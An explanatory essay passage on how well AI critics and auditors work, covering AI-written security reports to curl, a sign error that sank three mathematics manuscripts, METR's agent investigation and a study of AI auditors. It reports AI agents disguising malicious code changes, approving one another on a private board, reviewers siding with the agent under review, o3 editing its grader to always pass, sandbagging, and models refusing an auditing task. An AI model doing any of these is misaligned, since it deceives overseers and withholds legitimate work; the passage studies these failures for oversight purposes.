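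According to paddo, Anthropic measures some of what its reviewer misses by turning every past incident into a test case. The team adopts a new prompt, tool or model for the reviewer only if it improves the score. Incidents are known misses, so they provide an answer key, unlike acceptance rates. Anthropic also now stops the reviewer after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

### Security reports to curl

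Outsiders who receive AI criticism can describe it without a commercial interest in it. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, free software for transferring data over the internet that runs on billions of devices. In the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) debunks a report that an AI had invented. The function it called faulty didn't exist, the crash never happened, and the debugging tool output meant to prove the crash was made up.

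The report was therefore specific, and even included what looked like a witness. Its claims were easy to refute by testing them, but a maintainer had to do that for each new report, many times a day. In February 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws.

By October the problem had changed. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring. Curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, all involving AI to some degree, and they were typically accurate. Many included a good reproducer, meaning code or instructions that trigger the fault. Ending the rewards removed one motive for sending junk, but models were also improving, so it's hard to say which made the bigger difference.

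The reports are still repetitive and hundreds of lines long, and the models often fail to distinguish ordinary bugs from vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could exploit. Stenberg adds that human reporters have trouble with this distinction too.

A large batch of reports in November shows how much the second fault matters. Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that checks important free software, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, along with reproducers. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

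| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner's precision is 91% for real problems but only 11% for vulnerabilities. All five confirmed vulnerabilities were low severity. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which explains some of the gap.

A critic's reproducer can prove that a program has a bug without proving that anyone could exploit it. For example, a program might crash whenever its settings file contains a certain line. The reproducer works every time, but if only the program's owner can edit the file, an attacker gains nothing. To decide whether the bug is a vulnerability, a maintainer has to know how people use the program.

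The report that was completely wrong suggested a fix that would have replaced safe code in curl with the vulnerability the report described. Automatically applying every suggested fix would therefore have made curl less secure.

Accurate reports also take a lot of work to assess. According to Stenberg's slides, each one takes hours to days, and his weekly report of 24 October 2026 describes about ten new ones arriving per day. Two days later, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, the project began putting reports of low or medium severity on a public page where anyone can help assess them. Only the more serious ones stay private. Over the last few years, the maintainers could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below "high" severity.

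Curl also shows that AI critics can find nothing in code that still has vulnerabilities. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos couldn't find any more vulnerabilities in curl and that OpenAI's security scanner listed none. A competitor, AISLE, then ran its own system. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Fort (2026) says that AISLE had sent 29 reports by the next day and that it discovered six CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities). AISLE chose to publicise a case in which it beat its rivals, so this isn't a fair comparison of the three systems.

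### One sign and three manuscripts

A single checkable objection can invalidate several papers at once. The sign error that Retraction Watch described did this to three of OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts.

In a much simpler imaginary case, one paper calculates an area as 9 − 5 = 4 and constructs a square with that area. A second paper uses the square as the base of a pyramid. If the calculation should have been 5 − 9, the area would be −4, so neither the square nor the pyramid could exist. A critic has to show that the sign is wrong and that the construction depends on it, because pointing out the same error in a passing remark would be a nitpick.

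Authors have a motive to accept harmless comments on their papers and dispute fatal ones, so their approval is weak evidence that a comment matters. A withdrawal is much stronger evidence, because the authors give up their paper. Surveys that ask authors whether they found AI feedback useful can't provide this stronger evidence.

The three withdrawals make up 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but this isn't an estimate of how many contain errors, because hardly anyone could have read much of the collection by then.

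### AI auditors that take the wrong side

Auditors of AI agents have even more text to read. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about a security incident involving OpenAI's agents. The investigators had about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had only six days at OpenAI's offices, so they left much of the reading to other AI agents.

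Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. It was often difficult to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two data sets and reported them.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that METR used for the analysis, also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change an innocent description, and the reviewing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewing agent then said that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent under review had approval from "the board". This was a message board where the misbehaving agents talked to each other, so the approval came from other misbehaving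 agents.

Critics that endorse wrong answers have often made a similar mistake by checking an answer against its own framing. The second reviewer was supposed to correct the first but made the error worse. Any system that checks one model's findings with another copy of the same model has this weakness.

METR also couldn't rule out that its reviewers were lying, since some of the agents under investigation were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol too. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have noticed any. They believed a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

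### Auditing a million runs or a single one

METR's account describes one investigation without an answer key. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI auditors on records that people had already labelled for misbehaviour. The auditors included older models, such as GPT-5, and newer ones, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused the task when given the standard prompt.

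The best auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. These figures are for a false alarm rate of 5% on innocent runs. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that graded its work so that it always passed. An auditor can point to the edited function, and a programmer can quickly confirm the change. The sandbagging cases were more artificial. Researchers typically produced them by telling a model to sabotage its task and then deleting that instruction from its reasoning, so auditors may do better or worse on real sandbagging.

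Even a 5% false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs involve sandbagging. An auditor that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 raises 575 flags, of which 495 are false. Its precision is 14%, and it still misses 20 sandbagging runs. Hall and Thompson found that catching more of the misbehaviour means sorting through more false alarms. They concluded that the auditors they tested don't seem suitable when it is very important to catch nearly every case.

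They found the auditors much more promising for estimating how common misbehaviour is. In the same example, the auditor flags 5.75% of all runs. If the team knows both error rates, it can work back to the true share:

(5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 1%

This works even though most of the flags are wrong, but the estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the real rate is 5.5% and the team assumes 5%, the auditor flags about 6.2% of the runs and the estimate rises to 1.7%. The team therefore needs people to check a sample of its own runs, because an error rate measured on another team's runs may not apply.
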